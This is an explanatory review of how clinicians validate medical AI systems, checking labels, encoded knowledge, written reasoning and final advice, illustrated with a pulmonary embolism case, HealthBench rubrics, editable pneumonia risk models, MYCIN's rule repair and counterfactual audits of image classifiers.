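# How domain experts check the reasoning of AI systems, and what their oversight does to clinical decisions

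## What it means for an expert to validate an AI system

In expert validation, people trained in a field help determine whether an AI system is fit for use in that field. Most of the evidence about it comes from medicine, where AI systems read scans, estimate how likely a disease is and, in the case of language models, write diagnoses and treatment plans. The experts are the doctors, nurses and other clinicians who would otherwise do that work alone.

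So far these experts have mostly contributed annotation, the labelling of data for training or testing a model. According to *Attention based CNN-LSTM Network for Pulmonary Embolism Prediction* (2021), more than 80 chest radiologists labelled what was then the largest public collection of scans for lung clots, with a label for each slice of over 12,000 CT studies. Experts' involvement often ends there, as the review *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease* found for models that outline the heart on scans. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) looked at 37 projects that did involve clinical staff. The staff mainly described what they needed, helped fit the tool into the working day and shaped its screens. In six projects they helped choose the variables for training the model.

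### Four things an expert can check

An expert can check labels, the answers attached to the data, by reviewing the data and judging whether those answers are right. Developers train a model on some labels and score it against others. The labels used for scoring are called the reference standard, and errors in them make the accuracy figure less reliable.

In a knowledge check, an expert reviews the rules, associations or facts that a system relies on, apart from any one patient. In a reasoning check, the expert follows the system's steps from the evidence to the conclusion in a single case and looks for any that fail. An expert can also check only the final advice, by asking whether it is right for the patient.

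How much there is to check depends on the kind of system, since "reasoning" means something different in each.

An image classifier takes in a scan as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. It passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a score, say 0.93 for "clot". Other systems locate the clot or trace its outline. During training, a program adjusts the multipliers, often millions of them, until the scores match the experts' labels as closely as possible. A radiologist would not recognise any step in this arithmetic as an inference. Developers can add an explanation afterwards, such as a coloured map of the regions that most affected the score, but Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, warn that such explanations only approximate the model and can mislead.

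A risk score is far simpler. The Wells score, which doctors use when they suspect a lung clot, is a short list of findings with points for each. The case report *ST Elevation in aVR* applies 1.5 points for a pulse above 100, another 1.5 for an earlier clot, and 3 for the judgement that no other diagnosis is more likely. The reasoning is a sum that anyone can redo. But the score isn't quite objective, because one of the heaviest items is a doctor's opinion. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* counts this as a notable limitation, since two doctors may score the same patient differently. Other risk scores take their points from a statistical fit to past records. Doctors can still check the sum in these scores, but they may not be able to tell why each item has the weight it does.

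A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, from all the text so far (the question, the patient's notes and its own answer up to that point). The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many current models write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. A system's rationale is the explanation it gives for its answer, and faithfulness is the degree to which that rationale reflects what produced the answer. *Intelligence without intuition*, a study in which five experts rated how models from mid-2025 reasoned about low-back pain, cautions that the written steps may not be faithful. A rationale can be medically correct and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

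### One patient, four errors

In an invented case, a 52-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a pulse of 108, breathless since the morning. Six years ago she had a clot in her leg and took blood thinners for some months. The doctor has to determine whether she now has a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal clot in the arteries of the lungs.

The American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026) sets out the usual path to a diagnosis. The doctor first estimates the probability of an embolism. If it is below 50%, the doctor orders a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment released when the body breaks down a clot, and a normal result makes an embolism unlikely. If the probability is above 50%, or the D-dimer is raised, the patient needs imaging, normally a CT scan with contrast dye. The hospital in this example has a system with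 three parts: a risk score, a language model that reads the notes and recommends the next step, and a classifier that reads the scan. Suppose one thing goes wrong at a time.

Her scan shows a small clot in an outer branch of the artery, but the classifier reports nothing because the people who labelled its training scans left such clots unmarked. Real datasets have similar omissions. In *Unified-protocol voxel-level pulmonary embolism annotations for three public CT angiography datasets* (2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues had experts relabel three public collections under one written protocol. In one collection, where the original labels omitted clots in the smallest branches, the median number of clots per patient rose from two to three. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that image models readily reproduce errors of this kind. An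 expert who re-reads the training scans will find the fault. Checking the rules, reasoning and advice won't reveal it, because the medical rules are correct, "clear scan, so look for another cause" is a sound step, and the advice is sensible for someone with a clear scan. If the same annotators labelled the test scans, the accuracy figure also hides the fault, because a missed small clot counts as a right answer.

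In another version of this case, the labels are correct but the system's knowledge is faulty. The developers fitted the risk score to old hospital records, in which people with an earlier clot rarely had a new one because most were still taking blood thinners. The labels are correct because these people really were free of clots, but the fitted score subtracts points for an earlier clot. This woman stopped taking blood thinners years ago, yet the score puts her risk at 8%. Her D-dimer is normal, so the system advises against a scan, as it would for any low-risk patient. A specialist reading the list of weights, even with no patient in mind, would notice that the weight for an earlier clot is negative. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes something similar among people solving data-science problems with AI tools. They supplied clinical protocols that nobody could have inferred from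 the data, and caught flaws in how a model framed its problem before those flaws appeared in the results.

An error of reasoning could occur if the language model used the Wells score instead of the fitted score. In this example, the model writes that her chest X-ray is clear, her heart tracing is ordinary and nothing explains her breathlessness better than a clot. It then enters zero for the item that gives 3 points for that judgement, and arrives at 3 instead of 6. In the common two-level version of the score, more than 4 points means that a clot is likely and the patient goes straight to the scanner. At 3 points, a patient with a normal D-dimer needs no scan, and hers is normal. A knowledge check would miss the error because the model can recite the Wells rules correctly, and "normal D-dimer, no scan" again looks like everyday advice. Only someone who reads the steps will see that two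 of them contradict each other, and they can see this only because the error appears in the written steps. If the model had reached its advice in some other way and then written up a correct sum, the reader would have found no fault, which is why faithfulness matters so much for checking reasoning.

In the last case, the labels, rules and steps are all correct, but the advice could still seriously harm the woman. Her score is 6, and the system recommends a CT scan with contrast. When the doctor mentions the dye, she says it once made her throat swell shut at another hospital, which her notes don't record. She needs a ventilation/perfusion scan instead, a nuclear test that doesn't use this dye.

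In practice, an alert doctor might refuse to send home a breathless woman who has had a blood clot before, whatever score the system gave her. But that doctor would be making the diagnosis from scratch, which takes the time the hospital bought the system to save.

### Before, during and afterwards

Experts can do this checking before deployment, at the moment of decision, or afterwards by reviewing records.

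Experts can suitably check a system's labels and knowledge before deployment, when no patient is waiting. For *INSPECT* (2023), a dataset for lung clots, a program extracted labels from radiologists' reports, and experts labeled a sample themselves for comparison. The program got only 12 of 682 wrong, and the experts could see what kind of errors these were. In some reports, it had apparently mistaken a clot in the superior vena cava, a large vein that leads to the heart, for a clot in the lung.

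An AI system's reasoning and advice in a live case exist only at the moment of decision, when time is shortest. A clinician has to check them then for the check to help that patient. Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, says that a meaningful check requires the clinician to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to step in.

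Reviewing records afterwards comes too late to help the patients in them, but it exposes patterns that no single case could. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, reviewed 30,678 scans from a group of 17 hospitals and clinics. The commercial classifier they used had found 86.8% of the lung clots, compared with 94.9% in the test that its maker submitted to the US regulator. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the patients, and perhaps the software version, differed. At these sites, the classifier found 99.3% of the large clots that straddle the main artery but 72.9% of those in the smallest branches.

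An AI's measured accuracy also depends on the reference standard. Mansuri and colleagues took the radiologists' reports as the truth, so a clot that the AI found and the radiologist overlooked would count as a false positive for the AI. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a 2023 study of 3,316 patients scanned between 2018 and 2020, used two additional readers to review each scan on which the AI and the report disagreed. If those readers disagreed with each other, an experienced specialist decided. By that standard, the radiologists' reports had missed 60 clots and the AI had missed 23.

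### Disagreement, and what counts as success

A clinician who checks an AI system's advice must sometimes reject it. According to *Beyond Automation*, the European Union's AI Act calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to override them, meaning to make a decision that departs from the AI's advice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI tool flags a thyroid lump as probable cancer, but the specialist judges it to be a harmless cyst. To override the tool, the specialist must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient comes to harm if the tool was right.

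Agreeing with an AI system is easier than questioning it, and people tend to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A radiologist who glances at the 52-year-old's scan and moves on because the classifier flagged nothing has made an error of omission. Automation bias can also lead clinicians to change a correct decision to match the machine's. One proposed remedy is cognitive forcing, a design that makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's.

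None of this settles whether oversight works, because an override can also be a mistake. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), which tested doctors with a failing heart-sound classifier, proposes two criteria for success. The first is that the human with AI does better than AI alone, meaning the system with no human changing its answers. A less ambitious criterion is that the human with AI does no worse than the unaided baseline, which is how well clinicians do without any AI.

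Doctors using an AI can be compared with doctors alone or with the AI alone, and the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose doctors get 80 cases in 100 right, the AI gets 90, and doctors using the AI get 85. The AI has helped the doctors, but their final answers are less accurate than the AI's own. If the AI's score falls to 60 and the doctors using it score 70, they are correcting some of its errors, but patients would be better off if the AI were switched off. Which comparison matters depends on what the hospital would do otherwise, and few hospitals today would let the AI decide by itself. Much of the evidence comes from vignette studies, experiments in which clinicians work through written or recorded cases instead of treating patients.

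### Three views

One view is that expert labels and measured results are enough, so doctors can use a system that keeps scoring well against a sound reference standard without understanding how it works, as they do with an MRI machine. Another is that experts should also check the system's knowledge and reasoning, because a good score can hide an error such as a misplaced minus sign. Sokol and colleagues lean towards this view, asking for AI that supports doctors' thinking instead of giving them conclusions to accept or reject. A third view is that experts should not review every case, because a reviewer may do more harm than good where AI performs better alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) observes that AI alone can already outperform doctors who have access to the same AI on some complex reasoning tasks.

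Much of the disagreement is about facts. Trust in measured results depends on whether a system that scores well at one set of hospitals also does well at others, and with unusual patients as well as typical ones. Checking an AI's reasoning is worth an expert's time only if the written reasoning is faithful enough to expose errors and experts notice them. The case against routine review depends on how often clinicians override correct answers with wrong ones in real clinical practice, and on whether dividing the work better between clinicians and AI would make this less common.

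## The view that expert labels and measured results are enough

The case for relying on labels and test results starts with how medicine treats drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. They kept using both because patients who took them did better. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine can accept an opaque AI system on the same terms. He added that clinicians are opaque too, since a doctor who judges how age and other illnesses will change a treatment's effect relies on associations that colleagues can't inspect and might not share.

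London also thinks a convincing theory can do more damage than a missing one. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who were given high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group. If doctors insist on models they can follow, and those models are less accurate, some patients will go undiagnosed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if nothing makes up for that loss.

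Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using a system's output once the system has passed the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. Holm's main example is a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who called current explainable AI a "false hope" for health care. In the passage Holm quotes, they ask instead for validation in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups don't bear more of the errors.

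They object that explanations can mislead the people who read them. A heat map highlights part of a lung scan without showing what mattered about that part. A radiologist who already suspects a shadow there will probably assume that the shadow was the reason, and take the map as confirmation. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, a summary of their 2021 article. The review *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations may even make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Ghassemi still thinks explanations should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of Ghassemi's talks.

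Holm disagrees with the Validation View for decisions that doctor and patient make together, but accepts that validation may be enough for some others. Suppose an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She asks why this is better than the alternatives, and her doctor can only answer that the system is usually right. A defender of the view could reply that knowing how many women like her did well on each option would be more useful to her than an explanation that may not be true. But this reply works only if someone has run a trial comparing those options.

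### Where the right answers come from

Relying this heavily on measured results makes the experts who supply the right answers very important. Usually two or more experts label each case separately under written rules. Another expert, often a more senior one, settles the cases on which they differ, and the final labels become the reference standard.

Even labelling is difficult. In clinical text annotation, experts mark every phrase in a patient's notes that refers to a symptom, disease, drug or procedure, and match it to an entry in a medical vocabulary. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) used a vocabulary of more than 400,000 entries. "MS" in a note can mean mitral stenosis, multiple sclerosis, mental status or medical student. Without suggested labels, the study's median participant matched 76% of the reference standard.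 The standard was itself incomplete, so the researchers checked answers that it lacked and added the correct ones.

Raters disagree more when they judge written reasoning. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reports how consistently raters scored clinicians' written reasoning with a tool called IDEA. On a scale where 1 is perfect, consistency was between 0.53 and 0.64 with the original tool and 0.84 with a revised version.

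Suppose two experts judge whether scans show a clot. Each is right on 90% of scans, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81% of scans (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82%. An expert who is right on 90% of scans would therefore score only 82% if graded against the other's labels.

If one expert's labels serve as the reference standard, a flawless system scores only 90%, because the expert's ten wrong labels in every hundred count against it. A system that is right on 95% of scans scores 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), only four points lower. A system that has learned the expert's habits, including the mistakes, can score 100% while being wrong about 10% of patients, so a score well above 90% suggests that the system is imitating the expert.

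A third expert who settles the disagreements raises the ceiling to about 97% (0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9). But this assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent, and people with the same training may well overlook the same faint clots. It also matters which cases get a second look. In the 2023 study of lung-clot scans, the extra readers saw only the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed, so a scan still counted as clear if both had missed a clot. *To explain or not to explain?* also points out that some questions may have no answer that all clinicians would agree on.

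### When software suggests the labels

Expert time is scarce, so developers often let software propose labels for experts to correct. Levy and colleagues tested how this affects experts' work. Their 18 participants, 14 of them still medical students, annotated notes from a critical-care database.

In the first part, some participants saw ten suggested labels whenever they highlighted a phrase. They were good at noticing when the list lacked a correct label, and searched beyond it more than 80% of the time in those cases, compared with 17% when it included one. The researchers also deleted the correct label from some lists where participants had reason to expect it. Participants given these lists searched only 73% of the time and got 53% of the terms right, compared with 76% for people with intact lists or no lists.

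In the second part, the software highlighted phrases and labeled them before the participant started, and 15% of the labels were wrong. The median participant left only 17% of the wrong labels unchanged, but ten people accepted "persistence" as the label for a persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines the term as mental perseverance.

Participants with suggestions did worse on the terms that the software had left unmarked. They marked a median of 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. Only three people worked without suggestions, so this gap would be weak evidence by itself, but comparing participants with their own earlier work shows the same pattern. People who now had suggestions marked 12% fewer such terms on average than in the first part, while the others marked 4% more. Those with suggestions didn't notice the change, and in the exit survey they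 all believed that the pre-marked phrases had made the remaining ones easier to annotate. One participant, whose share fell from 63% to 37%, reported having double-checked for gaps. The size of the drop had no correlation with how well people had done before.

Participants with suggestions still found slightly more terms overall, which is what matters to someone who only wants the finished notes. But the terms they missed were disproportionately ones the old model had also missed, so if a developer trains the next model on these notes, it learns to ignore those terms too. A test that uses the same notes as the reference standard won't detect the problem. As one remedy, Levy and colleagues propose hiding the suggestions during the first pass, then having a second annotator use them to add missed terms.

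### From labels to rubrics

A label suits a question with one right answer, but a reply to a worried patient can be accurate and still be incomplete or incomprehensible. To score such replies, experts write rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question about one feature of the reply, so it works as a small label.

The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025. The conversations came partly from software and partly from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. A criterion might require the reply to include a particular fact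 or avoid jargon, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each criterion carries up to 10 points, or a penalty if it describes something harmful. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria apply to the reply. The score is the sum of those points divided by the highest possible total.

In an invented example, a man writes that he has been breathless since the morning, has one swollen calf and had a clot some years ago. He asks whether he can wait for his Monday appointment.

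| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency care now | +10 | yes | no |
| Asks whether he takes blood thinners | +6 | no | yes |
| Uses plain language | +4 | yes | yes |
| Says that waiting until Monday is safe | −8 | no | no |
| **Score** | | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50 |

Reply B gets half marks even though it could leave the man at home with a clot in his lungs. Real models show a similar weakness. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 test in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the score of any reply that fails a safety criterion, so that courtesy elsewhere can't make up for it. Averages over many conversations also hide bad replies. According to *Reasoning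 LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than their average.

Disagreement between experts affects rubrics both when physicians choose and weight the criteria and when someone decides whether a reply meets them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on whether replies met the criteria about as often as physicians agreed with each other. This makes it a reasonable substitute for a doctor as a grader, but it doesn't make its grades more certain than a doctor's.

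Scores on the original benchmark rose quickly. In OpenAI's 2025 chart, GPT-4o scored 32%, o3 60% and GPT-5 with extended thinking 67%. The benchmark's successor, HealthBench Professional (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), focuses on clinical tasks, and in about a third of its examples physicians were trying to make the model fail. For comparison, doctors in the matching specialty wrote their own answers, with web access and no time limit. At the launch in April 2026, these answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors.

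A score of 43.7 measures how many points the doctors' written answers earned on someone else's checklist, not how many cases they mishandle, and the company that built the test also sells the winning product. But for OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians also compared answers directly, across 3,500 reviewed responses, and rated those of the newer GPT-5.5 Instant above those that physicians had written. Physicians have now reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company, which turns their comments into new criteria. This is still expert labelling of answers, on a very large scale, and as Jiang and colleagues note, a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

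### Shortcuts, new hospitals and trials

People who want more than measured results object that a system can score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. A classifier could learn to recognise that machine's images and report pneumonia in all of them. The labels would be correct, and the score would be high because the test scans come from the same hospital. Audits of language models' written reasoning have found that they can also give right answers for wrong reasons.

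Defenders of this view reply that better testing will expose the shortcut. At a hospital that uses the same kind of machine for every patient, the classifier's score would drop, and people could see this without understanding the model. This is why Ghassemi and colleagues insist on testing in many different populations, and why London wants developers to look for the conditions under which accuracy breaks down and to keep auditing after deployment.

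The comparison with drugs is weaker here, though, because a pill contains the same chemical in every hospital, while a classifier's input changes with the scanner, the settings and the mix of patients. Good results at ten sites therefore give less reason to expect a classifier to work at an eleventh than they would for a drug. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem partly because it can undermine efforts to make sure that a model generalises.

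Trials are a stronger test than testing at new sites because they can measure what happens to patients, but for years there were few of them. Citing reviews from 2020, Genin and Grote wrote in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that most studies of medical AI analysed old data, took place outside clinics and measured stand-ins for patients' health. Larger trials have followed, and one in mammography screening is this view's best example.

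Only a trial would expose some shortcuts. The invented risk score that subtracted points for an earlier clot would look accurate at any hospital where most patients with earlier clots were still taking blood thinners. London discusses a real model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. In London's view, the model was correct about what happens under standard care, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care, a task for which nobody had validated it. A trial of that use could reveal the mistake, but only after some patients in the trial had been harmed.

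## The view that experts should check the knowledge and the reasoning

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping that hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass data through layers of arithmetic. But the team decided that these were too risky to use on patients, according to Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

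The reason came from a less accurate program in the same project, which expressed what it had learned as readable rules. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. Doctors expect the opposite, but the pattern, which London discussed, was real. It arose because these patients usually went straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) noted in a later talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Every label was correct, but the labels recorded only whether each patient lived or died, not that intensive care made the difference. A hospital that used such a model to choose whom to admit could have sent home asthma patients who needed admission to survive.

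The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same records. The team knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma variable. But they had found it only because someone had trained a readable program on the same data, and they worried that they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks would treat pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression, a weighted sum of the patient's findings. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

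This caution meant less accurate predictions. Researchers often measure such models by the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. London warned against preferring simple models because of this kind of loss in accuracy.

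### A model that doctors can edit

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a type of model meant to avoid this trade-off. It works out a separate contribution for each finding and adds them up:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + …

The model also has terms for a few pairs of findings, such as age and cancer. A doctor can look at each f as a graph of how the risk rises or falls with that finding. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving, and a total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%.

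Suppose a woman has asthma, and the baseline and her other findings add up to −2.0, a predicted risk of 12%. The asthma term subtracts 0.5, which lowers her total to −2.5 and her predicted risk to 8%. A hospital that admits everyone above 10% would send her home because she has asthma. If a doctor set the asthma term to zero, her predicted risk would return to 12% and the hospital would admit her.

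On the scale described above, this model scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is hard to read. So on these data, doctors could have a readable model without giving up accuracy. This answers London well when the data are a table of named findings, but much less well for scans and free text, because a single pixel or word has no fixed medical meaning that a doctor could check.

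The graphs also exposed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps again because those patients received earlier and more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, adds heart disease and says that the old neural network had probably learned these patterns too. The rule-based program of the time was readable, but it hadn't produced rules about these patterns, so reading its rules would not have exposed them.

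Once doctors have found such a term, they can delete it or redraw its graph. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the predictions up or down overall. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, in which the developers add a missing variable closely correlated with asthma and retrain the model. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk, as it should.

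Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, an editor for this kind of work, and used it on the same pneumonia model in discussion with a physician. They removed the asthma effect, which gave patients with asthma an average risk. That is probably still too low, but most of the patients with asthma in the records were in intensive care, so no one can tell from those records how they would have fared without it.

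The group also found that the predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100, to the level of someone 30 years younger. They raised it to match the risk of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of a random sample of 5,000 patients from the training data. The model now wrongly classed two of the 28, who had survived, as likely to die, and overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The patients' records show what happened under the care they received, so removing a pattern that this care created can reduce accuracy, and a developer who relied only on accuracy would restore the dangerous pattern.

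Experts who edit a model add their values to it as well as their knowledge. Wang and colleagues admit that people who reach 100 may really be hardier, so the physicians couldn't show that their edit was right. The physicians made the change because they would rather treat some patients unnecessarily than deny care to frail ones. They reasoned similarly about a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve had small dips at very high temperatures, and one physician worried that a child could die because their temperature fell in one of them. The physician said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer". For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more damage, the group would edit in the other direction.

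### Rules that doctors could trace and correct

Checking was easier in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s because people had written the rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Each rule linked some findings to a conclusion, with a number for how strongly the findings supported it. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a companion program that let a physician find and repair a fault in these rules without knowing how to program.

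In Davis's demonstration, MYCIN concludes that a patient's blood infection may come from *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the physician disagrees. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, number 184. In short, it runs:

- *If* the bacterium's family is unknown, and it is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and able to grow with or without oxygen,
- *then* there is weak evidence (0.3) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

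The physician confirms that the rule is correct but says it shouldn't have applied, because MYCIN should have already identified the family, Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then lists two rules that could have established this and marks the condition that stopped each one. One applies only to infections caught in hospital. The physician answers that both rules are correct and neither should have applied here, so a rule must be missing. The physician now only has to supply a rule that would identify the family in this patient, rather than explain blood infections in general.

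The physician types a new rule, number 383: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no other known site of infection) and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misreads the sentence and shows four conditions instead of two, and the physician corrects the error. Once the bacterial family is known, rule 184 no longer applies and the wrong diagnosis disappears.

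Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so the demonstration shows that a physician can trace an error step by step, but not how often physicians notice errors that nobody planted. It does make good use of experts' ability to spot errors quickly, even though they can't tell all they know, as described in *Interaction with Expert*, a set of University of Texas lecture notes. In the notes' example, a program suggested lung cancer in a 17-year-old with a persistent fever. The physician agreed that the symptoms fitted but would never expect the disease in someone so young, and the developers added rules about age. The physician might not have thought to mention age beforehand.

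A correction that fixes one case can cause errors in others, and this problem gets worse as the number of rules grows. *Ripple down rules* describes a method that avoids it by using each piece of knowledge only in the context in which the expert supplied it. Each correction becomes an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer.

In an invented example, a laboratory's program has a rule that if TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high and thyroid hormone is normal, the report should suggest early thyroid failure. The pathologist sees this comment on the report of a man who started thyroid tablets three weeks ago, whose TSH is high only because it takes weeks to settle. The program shows the pathologist the older case that led to the rule and prompts for a difference between the two patients. The pathologist selects the tablets and writes a new comment: "Too early to judge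 the dose; repeat in a month." This exception applies only when the original rule does and the patient has recently started tablets, so the older patient's report stays the same.

PEIRS, a system that added comments to hospital pathology reports, grew in this way. In nine months it acquired more than 950 rules, about five each working day, all written by a staff pathologist during routine work, without programming. A weakness of the method was that the pathologist had to enter the same knowledge more than once when a report needed several comments.

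Readable rules don't guarantee useful advice. The pathologist Bruce Friedman told CAP Today, a trade magazine, that expert systems had not fulfilled their potential, and that his laboratory had succeeded only with rules for internal use. Readable rules can also leave out the reasons behind them. When researchers tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, they found that the system couldn't justify them because nobody had recorded how the ideas within a rule were related. A physician who reads rule 184 learns what MYCIN will conclude, but has to supply the medical reason from memory.

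### Finding out what changes an image classifier's answer

An image classifier has no rules for experts to read and no asthma term for them to delete, but they can still learn something about it by changing an image and seeing whether the answer changes.

In 2023 DeGrave and colleagues used this approach on five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless spots that look like it. They trained an image-generating model to alter photographs so that the classifier's answer moved towards the opposite diagnosis but the picture otherwise changed little. Dermatologists then compared the versions and named the medically meaningful differences. For instance, if the spot in the "melanoma" version is darker and more unevenly coloured, the classifier probably responds to those features.

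The classifiers relied on the pattern of pigment within the spot, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends partly on the camera and the lighting, so a classifier that uses it could give the same spot a different diagnosis in another clinic.

A pair of altered images shows what changed, which a heat map doesn't. But if several features change at once, the dermatologist can't tell which one affected the score. The developers would have to vary each feature separately, for example by shifting only the colour balance in a thousand photographs and counting how many diagnoses change. To fix a fault, they would then have to retrain the classifier, perhaps on images with more varied lighting, and audit it again.

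Experts can also make the changes themselves. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, interviewed a data scientist who was building a legal model and couldn't follow the lawyers' explanations of their labels. So the lawyers made the smallest edit that would change a text's label, and then discussed why the label changed. Such an edit shows which words put the text in its original category, which the label alone doesn't show.

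### Grading a language model's steps

Doctors can at least read the steps that a language model writes. To grade them consistently, experts can list in advance the steps that a sound answer needs.

In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had physicians write out the reasoning steps for 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians worked on each question independently, and a third settled their disagreements. A model's reasoning score on a question is the fraction of these steps that its rationale covers.

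One question describes a 62-year-old man who develops a fever, a cough with pus and a new shadow on his chest X-ray after a week in hospital with a stroke. Which bacterium is most likely? The experts wrote three steps:

1. The fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection.
2. New pneumonia after a week in hospital is probably hospital-acquired.
3. In a patient like this who isn't on a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause.

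Llama-3.3-70B covered the first two points but chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, so it scored 2/3 for reasoning and 0 for its answer. These scores show that the model identified the patient's condition but lacked, or didn't use, the fact about which bacterium is most common. A wrong answer alone wouldn't distinguish this error from a failure to recognise pneumonia.

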